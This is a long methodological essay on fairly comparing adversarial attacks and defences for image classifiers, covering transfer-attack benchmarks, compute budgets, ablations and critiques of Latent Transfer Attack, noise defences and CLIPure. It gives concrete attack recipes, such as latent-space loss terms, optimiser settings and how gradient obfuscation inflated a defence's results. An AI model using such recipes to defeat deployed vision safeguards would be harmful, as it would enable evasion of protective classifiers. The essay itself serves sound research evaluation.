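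But an attack can leave a recognisable trace without using a new idea. In the main evaluation, Zhao and colleagues ran the gradient stabilisation attacks for 10 steps and the other iterative attacks for 50. If they used the same images here, the network may have learned to tell the attacks apart partly by their number of steps. RFA also produces a distinctive, smooth perturbation, but it does so by running an ordinary attack on an adversarially trained surrogate.

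A fairer test of a new attack would include its closest predecessor, run with different numbers of steps and different surrogates. If the network can't distinguish the new attack from its predecessor at one of those settings, the two probably do much the same thing to an image. If it can distinguish them at every setting, the images differ, but the developers still have to show which part of the attack causes the difference.

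## Whether a reported gain comes from the new idea

A higher success rate is evidence that a new attack differs from an older one in a way that matters, because two attacks that differ only in name should do equally well in the same experiment. But the rate also depends on the code, the settings, the amount of computation and the models under attack, so it supports the new idea only if these were the same for both attacks.

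Reported gains often don't come from the new idea. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list three recurring faults: papers test attacks on different models with different measures, rely on library code that nobody has checked against the original, and give some attacks more computation than others. A fourth fault is leaving out the closest earlier attack. Zhao and colleagues judged that only about half of the comparisons in earlier papers on transfer attacks were fair. For example, the paper that introduced TI, which shifts the image slightly, didn't directly compare it with DI, an earlier attack that randomly resizes and pads the image. Zhao and colleagues did, and found that TI was consistently worse.

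### One attack, two scores

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to hold everything but the attack constant. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and from the developers' own code. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, some with defences and some without.

Each attack can make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes the output and a backward pass computes the gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. The limit applies to passes rather than steps because some attacks restart several times or run a search inside each step. As Cinà and colleagues explain, a wrapper around the model counts the passes and saves the smallest successful perturbation. When the passes run out, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps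 running but can't improve its result.

AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack such as PGD ten times to find the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower limit, then narrows the gap by binary search. Each run gets about 200 of the 2,000 passes.

The score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let A be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, from zero to ε₀, the budget at which the best attack leaves no image correctly classified. With ρ for clean accuracy, an attack's optimality on one model is

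optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A(attack)) / (ρ · ε₀ − A(best))

An attack scores 1 if it always matches the best attack and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. The final score is the average over models, usually given as a percentage.

The area A equals ρ times the mean perturbation size d̄ for the images that the model originally classified correctly (counting a failure as ε₀). Clean accuracy therefore cancels out:

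optimality = (ε₀ − d̄(attack)) / (ε₀ − d̄(best))

Suppose ε₀ is 2, the best attack needs an average perturbation of 0.5, and another attack needs 0.8. The second attack scores 1.2/1.5, or 80%. If one very robust image raised ε₀ to 10 while the averages barely changed, the second attack would score 9.2/9.5, or 97%, although its perturbations would still be about 60% larger than the best attack's. An attack can therefore score highly while needing considerably larger perturbations than the best one, and scores are only comparable between attacks on the same models.

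The most striking result concerns APGD, the attack with an adaptive step size that AutoAttack uses. Its score depended heavily on whose code Cinà and colleagues ran:

| Images and norm | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9 (AdvLib) | 36.2 (original) | default loss |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0 (AdvLib) | 39.1 (original) | default loss |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9 (original) | 26 (ART) | number of random starts |

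AdvLib and ART are public libraries. ART starts APGD from five random points instead of one. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the passes before the search reached smaller budgets.

In the ImageNet comparisons, the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss. The different losses could plausibly explain the gap, since Croce and Hein had found that changing the loss strengthened APGD far more than its adaptive step did. But Cinà and colleagues didn't test this by running both implementations with the same loss, and on CIFAR-10 the two scored about the same under ℓ2. The paper's results are also inconsistent, because its table of top attacks lists the original code alongside AdvLib's at 95.9 for ImageNet ℓ2. The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but its subtotals of 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet add up to 650.

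A new ℓ2 attack that scored 70 on the same ImageNet models would seem to nearly double APGD's score if compared with the original code, but it would be 26 points worse than AdvLib's version. Even BIM, an attack from 2016, scored 97.3 on those models in the implementation from Foolbox, another library.

Some gains remain under these conditions. Under ℓ0, the σ-zero attack scored 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet, more than 12 points ahead of the next attack on both datasets. Some of the people who built AttackBench also developed σ-zero, but their code is public, so others can check the result.

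### More copies of the image

A transfer attack can compute several gradients per step, each on a different random copy of the image, and average them. SI does this with scaled pixel values, VT (variance tuning) with added noise, and Admix with a little of another picture mixed in. But the papers that introduced these attacks compared them with DI and TI run on a single copy per step.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much using unequal numbers of copies affects a comparison between attacks, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. VT, the newer attack, succeeded 68.62% of the time with 20 copies, about three points more than DI with one copy (65.38%). When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded 76.46% of the time, about eight points more than VT.

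They then ran all five attacks with five copies each on a ResNet-50 surrogate. DI, one of the two oldest, had the highest success rate on all four undefended targets, but not in every other test. VT did better against DiffPure, for example, and Admix scored 67% against Google Cloud Vision while DI scored 65%. The Google test used only 100 images per attack, so each rate has a standard error of about five points and the difference means little.

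Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety of its copies, which they measured by how much each transformation changes the model's highest logit. The figure was 0.23 for DI, below 0.002 for TI, SI and VT, and −0.035 for Admix. These figures match which methods transferred best and worst, but not the order in between, because VT had a lower figure than SI and still transferred better.

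In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether VT's correction adds anything beyond noise and averaging. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 methods. Their baseline for VT adds random noise to the image and averages the gradients, with the same number of backward passes as VT but no correction. They built similar baselines for IR, which penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, and for TAIG, which uses integrated gradients. All three baselines were stronger than the original attacks. They conclude that most of the benefit may come from random changes and averaging, rather than from what the original papers claimed.

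VT's equations, which reduce to an average gradient over noisy copies, point the same way.

### Why two careful studies disagree about DI

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DI is no longer ahead. The table compares the two studies, which both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The first column of results gives the mean over the four undefended targets, and the second gives the published average over thirteen models and defences, including the surrogate.

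| Attack | Year | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 2019 | 76.2% | 49.6% |
| TI | 2019 | 72.6% | 38.8% |
| SI | 2020 | 67.7% | 47.9% |
| VT | 2021 | 72.7% | 52.7% |
| Admix | 2021 | 62.5% | 56.6% |

The results probably differ because the studies controlled for different things. Zhao and colleagues reduced each attack to its core technique and gave it five copies and 50 steps. Wang and colleagues gave every attack ten steps and the momentum of MI-FGSM, but set the other parameters separately for each attack. Admix normally averages several copies and includes SI's scaling, while DI normally uses one copy. Admix is therefore stronger in its usual form, but DI's transformation is better when both attacks are reduced to their core technique and use the same number of copies.

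Another result from Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. DEM is a variant of DI that averages the gradients from several copies, each resized by a different factor. It scored 68.1%, well above Admix. The choice of factors may account for some of the gain, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of copies.

TI's low score in the second study may be partly due to its usual implementation, which smooths the gradient because that is faster than shifting the image many times. Li and colleagues used actual shifts because they found them more effective.

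The comparison by Zhao and colleagues is better for judging whether Admix's mixing improves on DI's resizing, because the number of copies can't explain the result. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is more useful for someone choosing a ready-made attack.

### Later attacks with lower scores

VMI-FGSM, which combines VT with MI-FGSM, averages 52.7%. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after it, ten have lower averages, including AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%). Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons.

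But this comparison isn't equal either, because VT usually computes about 20 gradients per step, or about 200 over ten steps, while AI-FGTM computes one per step. MI-FGSM, at 38.3%, is more closely related to AI-FGTM and uses about the same amount of computation. AI-FGTM is two points worse than MI-FGSM and 16 points worse than VMI-FGSM. Its new step rule still doesn't help in this test, but the larger gap is due more to VMI-FGSM's extra gradients than to that rule.

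Whether a new attack looks like an improvement can depend on which related attack it is compared with. I-FGS²M differs from I-FGSM only in the size of its steps, which are larger on pixels with larger gradients. It averages 31.4%, above I-FGSM's 27.7% but below MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. The new step sizes therefore improve the attack, but less than momentum does.

MEF is at the top of the same table, with 77.5%. Among the attacks that transform the image, OPS is the best, with 91.2%, followed by L2T with 76.4%. OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations. It also has the highest success rate of all the attacks in both groups on each of the twelve models and defences other than the surrogate, so its lead isn't due to a single easy target.

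These gains are much harder to dismiss than a difference of two points. But the tables don't show how many gradients each attack computed, so they can't show how much of OPS's lead comes from its idea and how much from computation. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend that future papers report how much computation an attack uses. The lead also depends on the attacker's goal. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, L2T averaged 56.6% and OPS 37.7%.

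### Gains over a weak starting point

Many papers test a new idea by adding it to I-FGSM, which is so weak on unseen models that almost anything improves it. Li and colleagues built a stronger baseline by trying combinations of known techniques. The best combination adds noise, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses momentum with a gradient computed slightly ahead of the current point. They then added published ideas to both I-FGSM and the stronger baseline. The table gives the target models' mean accuracy under attacks made with a ResNet-50 surrogate at ℓ∞ 8/255, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

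| Added idea | Added to I-FGSM | Added to the stronger base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| NAA | 70.34% | 38.04% |
| SGM | 72.56% | 31.97% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% |

RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, lowers the targets' accuracy by 40 points when added to I-FGSM but raises it by seven points when added to the stronger base. Averaged over ten surrogates, accuracy falls from 91.58% to 72.65% when NAA is added to I-FGSM, but is almost unchanged when NAA is added to the stronger base, going from 42.42% to 42.60%.

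SGM and MoreBayesian both still help with the stronger base. SGM sends more of the gradient through a network's shortcut connections, and MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate to represent many possible networks. Li and colleagues developed MoreBayesian, but they tuned every method's settings on a separate set of 500 images, which reduces the risk that they favoured their own.

A new idea can differ from an old one even if its gain disappears when the two are combined. NAA weights internal features and DI resizes pictures, but both may keep the perturbation from relying on quirks of the surrogate. If so, adding one to the other helps less. A paper still can't claim that NAA strengthens the best available attack if it only shows a gain over I-FGSM.

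Untuned settings can also weaken a baseline. GAP, an early attack, trains a generator network to produce perturbations, with a chosen limit on their size during training. Zhao and colleagues varied this training limit from 4 to 32 brightness steps and tested each generator at several limits. When perturbations were limited to 16 steps at test time, the success rate varied by about 25 percentage points depending on the training limit. A later attack could therefore beat GAP by a wide margin just because the training limit was chosen well for its own generator and badly for GAP.

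### A protocol for a fair comparison

These cases suggest the following procedure for a new attack:

1. Find the earlier attack that differs from it in the fewest parts, even if surveys put the two in different categories. Include the strongest existing attack of the same kind as well.
2. Run them in the same codebase, after checking that the older attack reproduces its published results.
3. Give each attack the same number of forward and backward passes, counting copies, restarts and surrogates, and put the same effort into tuning each one on separate images.
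4. Remove the new part and spend the passes it used on something ordinary, such as averaging over noisy copies. Then add the new part to a strong base as well as a weak one.
5. Repeat the comparison on several surrogates, targets and defences.
6. Measure how visible the perturbations are, because a shared pixel budget doesn't make them equally visible.

Steps 1 to 4 test whether the gain comes from the new part, and the last two test how far the gain extends and what drawbacks the new part has. For a defence, the fourth step means training the same network with and without the new part, as Xie and colleagues did for their denoising blocks.

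An ablation is most informative when it varies the new part gradually. PI, a relative of MI-FGSM, computes its gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image and chooses that point using only the previous gradient. The older NI-FGSM uses all the accumulated gradients for this. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of past gradients from 1 to 100 and found that the attack succeeded less often as the number rose. Nothing else changed between runs, so the experiment shows that PI beats NI-FGSM because it uses only one past gradient.

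Several targets are necessary because two attacks with similar averages can perform very differently on individual targets. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TI and MI-FGSM have almost the same average success rate, at 38.8% and 38.3%. But TI succeeds more often against DiffPure (32.3% compared with 13.3%) and less often against Swin, a vision transformer (19.0% compared with 28.1%). A paper that tested only one of these targets could report a large advantage for either attack, depending on which target it chose.

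The targets also need to receive images as they would in practice. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each adversarial image as an ordinary file before testing it, because some papers use unrounded pixel values that an image file can't store. Li and colleagues found that under I-FGSM the targets had 86.16% accuracy when they received the images directly and 87.79% after each target's usual resizing and cropping. This 1.6-point difference is as large as AdaMSI-FGM's lead over MI-FGSM.

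Randomness matters less, at least with enough images. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images each and found standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points. They found no statistical analysis in any of the original papers on the 23 attacks they tested.

Visibility can differ a lot within the same pixel budget. Zhao and colleagues limited every attack to 16 brightness steps per value. Their PSNR figures correspond to these typical changes:

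| Attack | PSNR | Typical change per value | Success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 dB | 10.0 steps | 79.6% |
| DI | 28.0 dB | 10.2 steps | 99.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 24.9 dB | 14.6 steps | 85.7% |
| CDA | 24.2 dB | 15.7 steps | 99.2% |

DI succeeds far more often than PGD while changing the image by almost the same amount, so larger perturbations can't explain its gain. MI-FGSM's smaller gain could come partly from using more of the perturbation budget. One could check this by lowering MI-FGSM's budget until its PSNR matches PGD's, then comparing their success rates again.

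A single measure of visibility isn't enough, because the measures disagree. Compared with PGD, RFA has a much worse PSNR (24.5 dB) but a better score on SSIM, which measures how well an image keeps its local structure. RFA's perturbations are large but smooth, so they leave edges and textures mostly intact.

### When equal settings are unfair

The main objection to this protocol is that equal settings can handicap a method designed for different ones. Most implementations of Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, run it several times, for 10,000 steps each, to find the constant c. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it to fit both the steps and the search for c into 2,000 passes. Its ℓ∞ version then scored only 62.5 on CIFAR-10, which may be due more to the shortened run than to the attack itself.

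The same problem arises in TA-Bench. To save computation, Li and colleagues used only one copy of the image per step when they combined techniques. Adding SI or Admix to their strongest base then slightly weakened the attack, as the targets' mean accuracy rose from 42.42% to 43.12% with SI and 44.11% with Admix. But both techniques normally average over several copies, so they may still help with their usual settings. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that so many changes at once leave an image unlike anything the surrogate was trained on.

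Comparing attacks at the same number of steps can also be unfair. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum, such as MI-FGSM, did best after about ten steps and could then get worse on other models as they overfit the surrogate. Most of the other iterative attacks needed about 50 steps, so the main comparison didn't use the same number for every attack.

The objection justifies testing attacks at more than one setting, but not letting researchers each choose their own. Suppose attack A succeeds 60% of the time with 10 gradients and 65% with 200, while attack B succeeds 45% and 80% of the time. A is better by 15 points with 10 gradients, and B is better by 15 points with 200. A paper that reported only one of these results would mislead its readers, while a curve of success against the number of gradients would show both. The developers can tune each attack at every point on the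 curve and mark the settings that its own paper recommends.

Giving a baseline equal computation also helps little if the baseline can't use it well. If VT gets 200 gradients, MI-FGSM could match that by taking 200 steps, but the extra steps could make its attacks transfer worse. A better baseline takes ten steps and averages 20 gradients from noisy copies at each step. When Li and colleagues compared VT with a baseline of this kind, VT lost its advantage.

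## Three candidates judged step by step

The same steps apply to attacks and defences. The first is to state what the method changes, what limits the change and where success is measured. The second is to find the nearest earlier method and set aside what the two share. The new method has a good case for novelty if the remaining parts change what an attacker can reach or a defence can resist, and a fair comparison shows that those parts cause the difference.

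*Latent Transfer Attack* (March 2026) searches for adversarial images in a generator's latent code. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) adds random noise inside a network as a defence. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025, with published code) uses noise to clean up CLIP's image embeddings.

| | Latent Transfer Attack | Gu and Rigazio's noise | CLIPure-Diff |
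|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the latent code of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder | values at the input and inside the network | CLIP's image embedding |
| What picks the change | the gradient of a surrogate's loss | chance | the gradient of a likelihood estimate |
| What limits it | a soft penalty on pixels | the noise strength σ | the number and size of the steps |
| Where success counts | the target's label | the defended network's label | the defended network's label |

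### Latent Transfer Attack

Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a 256 × 256 picture x into a code of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers. The attack starts from this code, z₀, and searches for a code z that minimises

−(average of L(f(T(D(z))), y) over random T) + 10 · (average of max(0, |D(z) − x| − ε) over all pixel values)

D is the decoder, f the surrogate, L the cross-entropy and T a random resizing and cropping. The first term rewards images that still fool the surrogate after T is applied. The second penalises pixel changes larger than ε = 16/255. The search runs the Adam optimiser for 150 steps and samples four random T at each step. Every ten steps, it blurs the change made so far, z − z₀, to suppress speckles.

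The table gives results with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The success rates are averages over the unseen networks, recalculated to exclude the surrogate. The changes per pixel value come from the published PSNR figures. The last column comes from a small study in which eight people judged whether each picture was original or modified.

| Attack | Four convolutional networks | Four transformers | DiffPure | Typical change per value | Judged original |
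|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 21.9% | 11.5 steps | 11.5% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 26.9% | 11.5 steps | not tested |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 35.5% | 17.4 steps | 57.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 63.9% | 19.7 steps | 19.0% |

P2FA does better on the convolutional networks, and the latent attack's lead comes from the transformers and the defences.

The nearest earlier method is in *Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023). It also encodes a picture with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, follows the gradient of the cross-entropy in the latent code and decodes the result. Zheng conceded that the basic framework "is not novel" and traced attacks on a VAE's latent code back to 2017. Zheng's experiments also found better transfer. With a ConvNeXt surrogate, the latent attack cut a ResNet-101's accuracy to 39.0%, while PGD left it at 55.7%. But PGD could change each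 pixel by at most ten brightness steps, while the latent attack had no pixel limit. *Latent Transfer Attack* cites neither Zheng's paper nor that of Shukla and Banerjee, whose title also refers to attacks "in the latent space". The second omission matters less, because Shukla and Banerjee train a generator to produce the images instead of searching for a code for each one.

DiffAttack is less closely related. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), Chen, Chen and colleagues alter a partly noised version of the code, which Stable Diffusion then denoises before decoding. One extra loss spreads the diffusion model's attention evenly over the picture, away from the labelled object, and another preserves the layout. Zheng considered the denoising too destructive for a comparison, because in one example it had changed a vegetable and removed a watermark.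 *Latent Transfer Attack* distinguishes itself from such methods on the grounds that they typically denoise in pixel space or train extra networks, but DiffAttack does neither. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) groups DiffAttack with a later attack that runs PGD on Stable Diffusion's latents.

Compared with Zheng's attack, the new one adds the random resizing, the pixel penalty and the blurring. It also uses a stronger optimiser and five times as many steps. The paper describes the three additions as support for its central idea of searching the latent space, which Zheng had already published. Each addition also resembles something older. Attackers have averaged over random transformations since at least 2018, and according to Shukla and Banerjee, AdvGAN already used a soft penalty to limit its perturbations.

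The additions don't let the attacker reach new images, since Zheng's search had the same kind of decoder and no pixel limit at all. They could still steer the search to better ones. The ablation tests this, and is more thorough than most:

| Version | Average success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search alone | 96.8% | 19.87 dB |
| With random resizing | 98.1% | 19.31 dB |
| With the pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 dB |
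| With blurring | 82.0% | 22.98 dB |
| With all three | 89.9% | 22.26 dB |

The first row is essentially Zheng's algorithm with more computation, and it succeeds more often than the finished attack. Blurring lowers the success rate by almost 15 points and makes the changes less visible. Random resizing then recovers about eight of these points, although it adds only 1.3 without blurring. This difference is mostly a ceiling effect rather than an interaction between the two parts, because resizing removes a similar share of the failures in both cases, 41% in one and 46% in the other. Taking fewer steps also makes the changes less visible and the attack weaker, and nobody has shown that blurring offers a better trade-off.

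The pixel penalty hardly works as a budget. Average success stays between 89.5% and 89.9% whether ε is 4, 8, 16 or 32 brightness steps. With a hard limit, halving the budget can halve an attack's success, as it did for CDA. The penalty is weak because tightening ε from 32 steps to 4 can raise it by at most 10 × 28/255, or about 1.1, while pushing the true class's probability from 10% down to 0.1% improves the formula's other term by 4.6. The attack's lead over others was largest, at 19 points, with a VGG-16 surrogate, where the typical change also grew to about 29 steps.

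Size isn't the only factor, though. P2FA's smaller changes were slightly easier for people to spot, and the two attacks score almost the same on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference. The paper's explanation is that the decoder favours smooth, low-frequency changes, which survive resizing and carry over between architectures.

Pixel attacks can be smooth too. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) optimises only the low frequencies of a pixel perturbation, without a generator. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that such attacks work better because of the low frequencies, not because the search space is smaller. The gain was significant only against defended models. Smoothness could therefore explain the results against DiffPure, but this finding gives no reason to expect a 14-point lead on undefended transformers.

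Separating these explanations would require comparing the latent attack with a pixel attack that uses the same 150 steps, the same four resized copies per step and a low-pass filter, and that runs until its changes to the images are equally visible. The paper doesn't include this comparison. All seven baselines used their own recommended settings, and none of them is Zheng's attack or OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

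*Latent Transfer Attack* is therefore a new combination without a new mechanism, because its parts do roughly what they do elsewhere. Its best claim is the finding that a plain search of this latent space transfers unusually well to transformers and through purifiers. If the missing pixel attack did equally well, that result would be due to smooth perturbations rather than the decoder. The finding would be substantial if the latent attack kept its lead at equal visibility. Clearly beating Zheng's attack at equal visibility and with equal computation would strengthen the case for the combination.

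### Random noise inside the network

Gu and Rigazio hoped that a little noise would push an adversarial image out of the small region where the network misclassifies it. They added Gaussian noise either to the input layer alone (L1) or to the input and all hidden layers (L\*), and averaged the predictions of 20 noisy runs. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, L\* with σ = 0.1 corrected more than 35% of the adversarial images with little loss of accuracy on clean images. They concluded that the noise didn't remove enough of the perturbation.

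They also trained a network with noise and measured how much distortion an attack needed to fool it almost every time. The average was 0.087 with ordinary training, 0.095 with noise at the input, and 0.099 with noise at the hidden layers as well. So by the end of 2014 they had tried hidden-layer noise in both training and prediction, and had averaged over repeated runs. The noise layers of Random Self-Ensemble, published three years later, combine these techniques.

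Whether the mechanism is identical depends on what "noise applied at" a hidden layer means. Let a layer compute φ(Wx + b), where φ is the activation function. There are at least three readings:

- noise before the activation function: φ(Wx + b + η)
- noise after it: φ(Wx + b) + η
- noise in the weights: φ((W + N)x + b) = φ(Wx + b + Nx)

The last two expressions are equal, so weight noise acts like noise added before the activation function, but with a different strength. If every entry of N has standard deviation σ, every entry of Nx has standard deviation σ‖x‖₂. For σ = 0.1 and an input with ‖x‖₂ = 9, that is 0.9, nine times as strong as under the first reading. The noise is also stronger for bright pictures than for dark ones.

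Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh had this problem in 2019 in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They had no reference code and couldn't tell from the text which reading was right. They chose the weights, partly because that was easy to implement and partly because their own defence, RPENN, also perturbs weights. They made an exception for the input layer, which has no weights.

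The 2014 text fits noise on the values better, because it uses the same words for the hidden layers as for the input layer, where the noise can only be on values. This is an inference from wording, and it doesn't establish whether the noise is added before or after the activation function.

The guess affected the comparison between older defences as well as the experiment. Potdevin and colleagues distinguish Random Self-Ensemble from weight noise because Random Self-Ensemble perturbs activations. If Gu and Rigazio perturbed activations too, the two older defences don't differ in this respect. Readers can interpret a vague description of earlier work narrowly to support a claim of novelty or broadly to reject it.

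It also limits what we can learn from the re-implementation. Potdevin and colleagues tested the defences on VGG19, an ImageNet network, and added a version, L+, with noise only in the weights. To their surprise, input noise alone did best overall. But their L\* used one σ for both the pixels and the weights. The best σ that kept 99% of clean accuracy was 2.46 for input noise and 0.00047 for L\*, about 5,000 times smaller. At that level, the noise on the pixels is about a two-thousandth of a brightness step, so L\* was in effect L+. The experiment therefore compares input noise with weight noise, and can't show whether noise on embeddings adds anything to noise on pixels. The adversarial images also came from attacks on the undefended network. An attacker who averages over the noise would be a harder test.

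To narrow down the three readings, one could rebuild the small digit networks of 2014, which would take little compute, and check which reading reproduces the published error curves. The original code would show which reading is correct.

Whether Gu and Rigazio added their noise to the activations or the weights, a paper submitted today that adds Gaussian noise to embeddings and averages the predictions doesn't have a new mechanism. Jin, Dundar and Culurciello used activation noise in training in 2015, and Random Self-Ensemble used it in both training and prediction in 2017. Random Self-Ensemble is a new combination of training noise and prediction noise, with a new analysis and much better tests, and it has a stronger claim to the mechanism if Gu and Rigazio's noise was on the weights.

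A new version could still contribute a finding, even with a mechanism from 2014. Gu and Rigazio's comparison, 0.099 against 0.095 on one small network, is weak evidence that hidden-layer noise beats input noise. A paper that tuned the two separately, attacked both with averaged gradients and found a consistent gap would give stronger evidence of which works better.

### CLIPure

CLIPure purifies the embedding of an image and leaves the pixels alone. The version that uses noise, CLIPure-Diff, works like this:

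1. CLIP's encoder turns the image into an embedding z, which the defence splits into a direction and a length.
2. The defence mixes the embedding with Gaussian noise η, giving √α · z + √(1 − α) · η.
3. A diffusion model estimates the noise. It follows the design of DiffusionPrior, the part of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 that produces CLIP embeddings, so a small error suggests that z resembles the embedding of an ordinary picture.
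4. The defence adjusts the direction of z to reduce the error, restores the length and repeats.
5. CLIP compares the adjusted embedding with the captions for each class, as usual.

The defence adds noise to the embedding only to measure the error, then discards the noisy embedding, whereas DiffPure denoises the noisy image and classifies the result. LM-EDM, a purifier from 2023, is a closer predecessor than DiffPure because it maximises a diffusion model's likelihood estimate in the same way, but on the pixels.

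The parts that aren't shared are the move to CLIP's embedding and the separate treatment of the embedding's length. Zhang and colleagues report that they struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet without the separate treatment, so it is more than a technicality. They also introduced CLIPure-Cos, which uses no noise and no diffusion model. It moves the embedding towards that of a caption with the class name left blank, "a photo of a."

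The reason for moving to embeddings was that the likelihood estimates separated adversarial pictures from clean ones far better in CLIP's space than in pixel space when Zhang and colleagues tested them on adversarial versions of 512 ImageNet pictures. But the attack in this test targeted CLIP without the defence. An attacker who knows about the likelihood estimate can look for an image that fools CLIP and whose embedding still scores as likely.

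On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the reported robust accuracy was 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff, 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos and 71.7% for LM-EDM. Even if these figures are accurate, they don't show that the noise helps, since CLIPure-Cos did better without it. They also don't isolate the effect of purifying embeddings, because the comparison with LM-EDM also changes the classifier and the diffusion model.

The figures were wrong. Step 4 uses a gradient, and an attacker has to differentiate through it to see how the purification depends on the image, but the evaluation code had this switched off. Zhang and colleagues have since added a notice to their paper saying that the test wasn't a genuine adaptive attack and that the setting obfuscated the gradients. When *TARO* (2026), which proposes another purifier, repeated the AutoAttack test with the full calculation, robust accuracy fell to 0.0% for both versions.

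A little algebra could have raised the alarm about CLIPure-Cos. Let u be the direction of the image's embedding, t that of the blank caption and tₖ that of the caption for class k. Every step moves u within the plane that contains u and t, so the purified direction always has the form au + bt. Apart from a factor that all classes share, the new score of class k is

a(u · tₖ) + b(t · tₖ)

The first term is the old score, rescaled, and the second raises the scores of captions that resemble the blank one. If the captions for "cat" and "dog" resemble it equally, the second terms cancel, and the purification can't change which of the two scores higher (*a* has to be positive, or clean images would lose their labels). An attack that has put "dog" above "cat" then still works. A defence this simple was unlikely to keep 91.1% accuracy when the best model on RobustBench keeps about 75%.

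CLIPure and *ATAC* (2025) also make overlapping claims to be first, perhaps without anyone noticing. In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues described CLIPure as the first purification method in a multimodal latent space, as far as they knew. Nine months later, *ATAC* described its defence as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to correct visual embeddings directly "in CLIP's feature space", which CLIPure-Cos already did. The first paper uses the terms "purification" and "latent space" and the second uses "correction" and "feature space", so a keyword search could easily miss the overlap.

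The problem with testing remains. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses Gaussian noise to decide how to correct CLIP's features, and computes its attacks before applying the defence. It states that the attack "does not observe the defensive intervention". That is a legitimate threat model if a paper declares it, but CLIPure shows that such a result may be weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

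CLIPure-Diff is a new combination, since it joins likelihood maximisation with an existing diffusion model of CLIP embeddings, unless an earlier paper did the same. CLIPure-Cos arguably has a new mechanism, because it works without a generative model, although the algebra reduces it to a shift in the class scores. The supposedly most important finding, that purifying embeddings makes CLIP robust, no longer has any support. *TARO* cautions that CLIPure's failure doesn't mean every defence that optimises at prediction time fails. To support the claim for CLIPure again, someone would have to add it to an encoder that already has some robustness, such as FARE's, attack the whole system with full gradients, and show that it keeps more accuracy than the encoder does alone.
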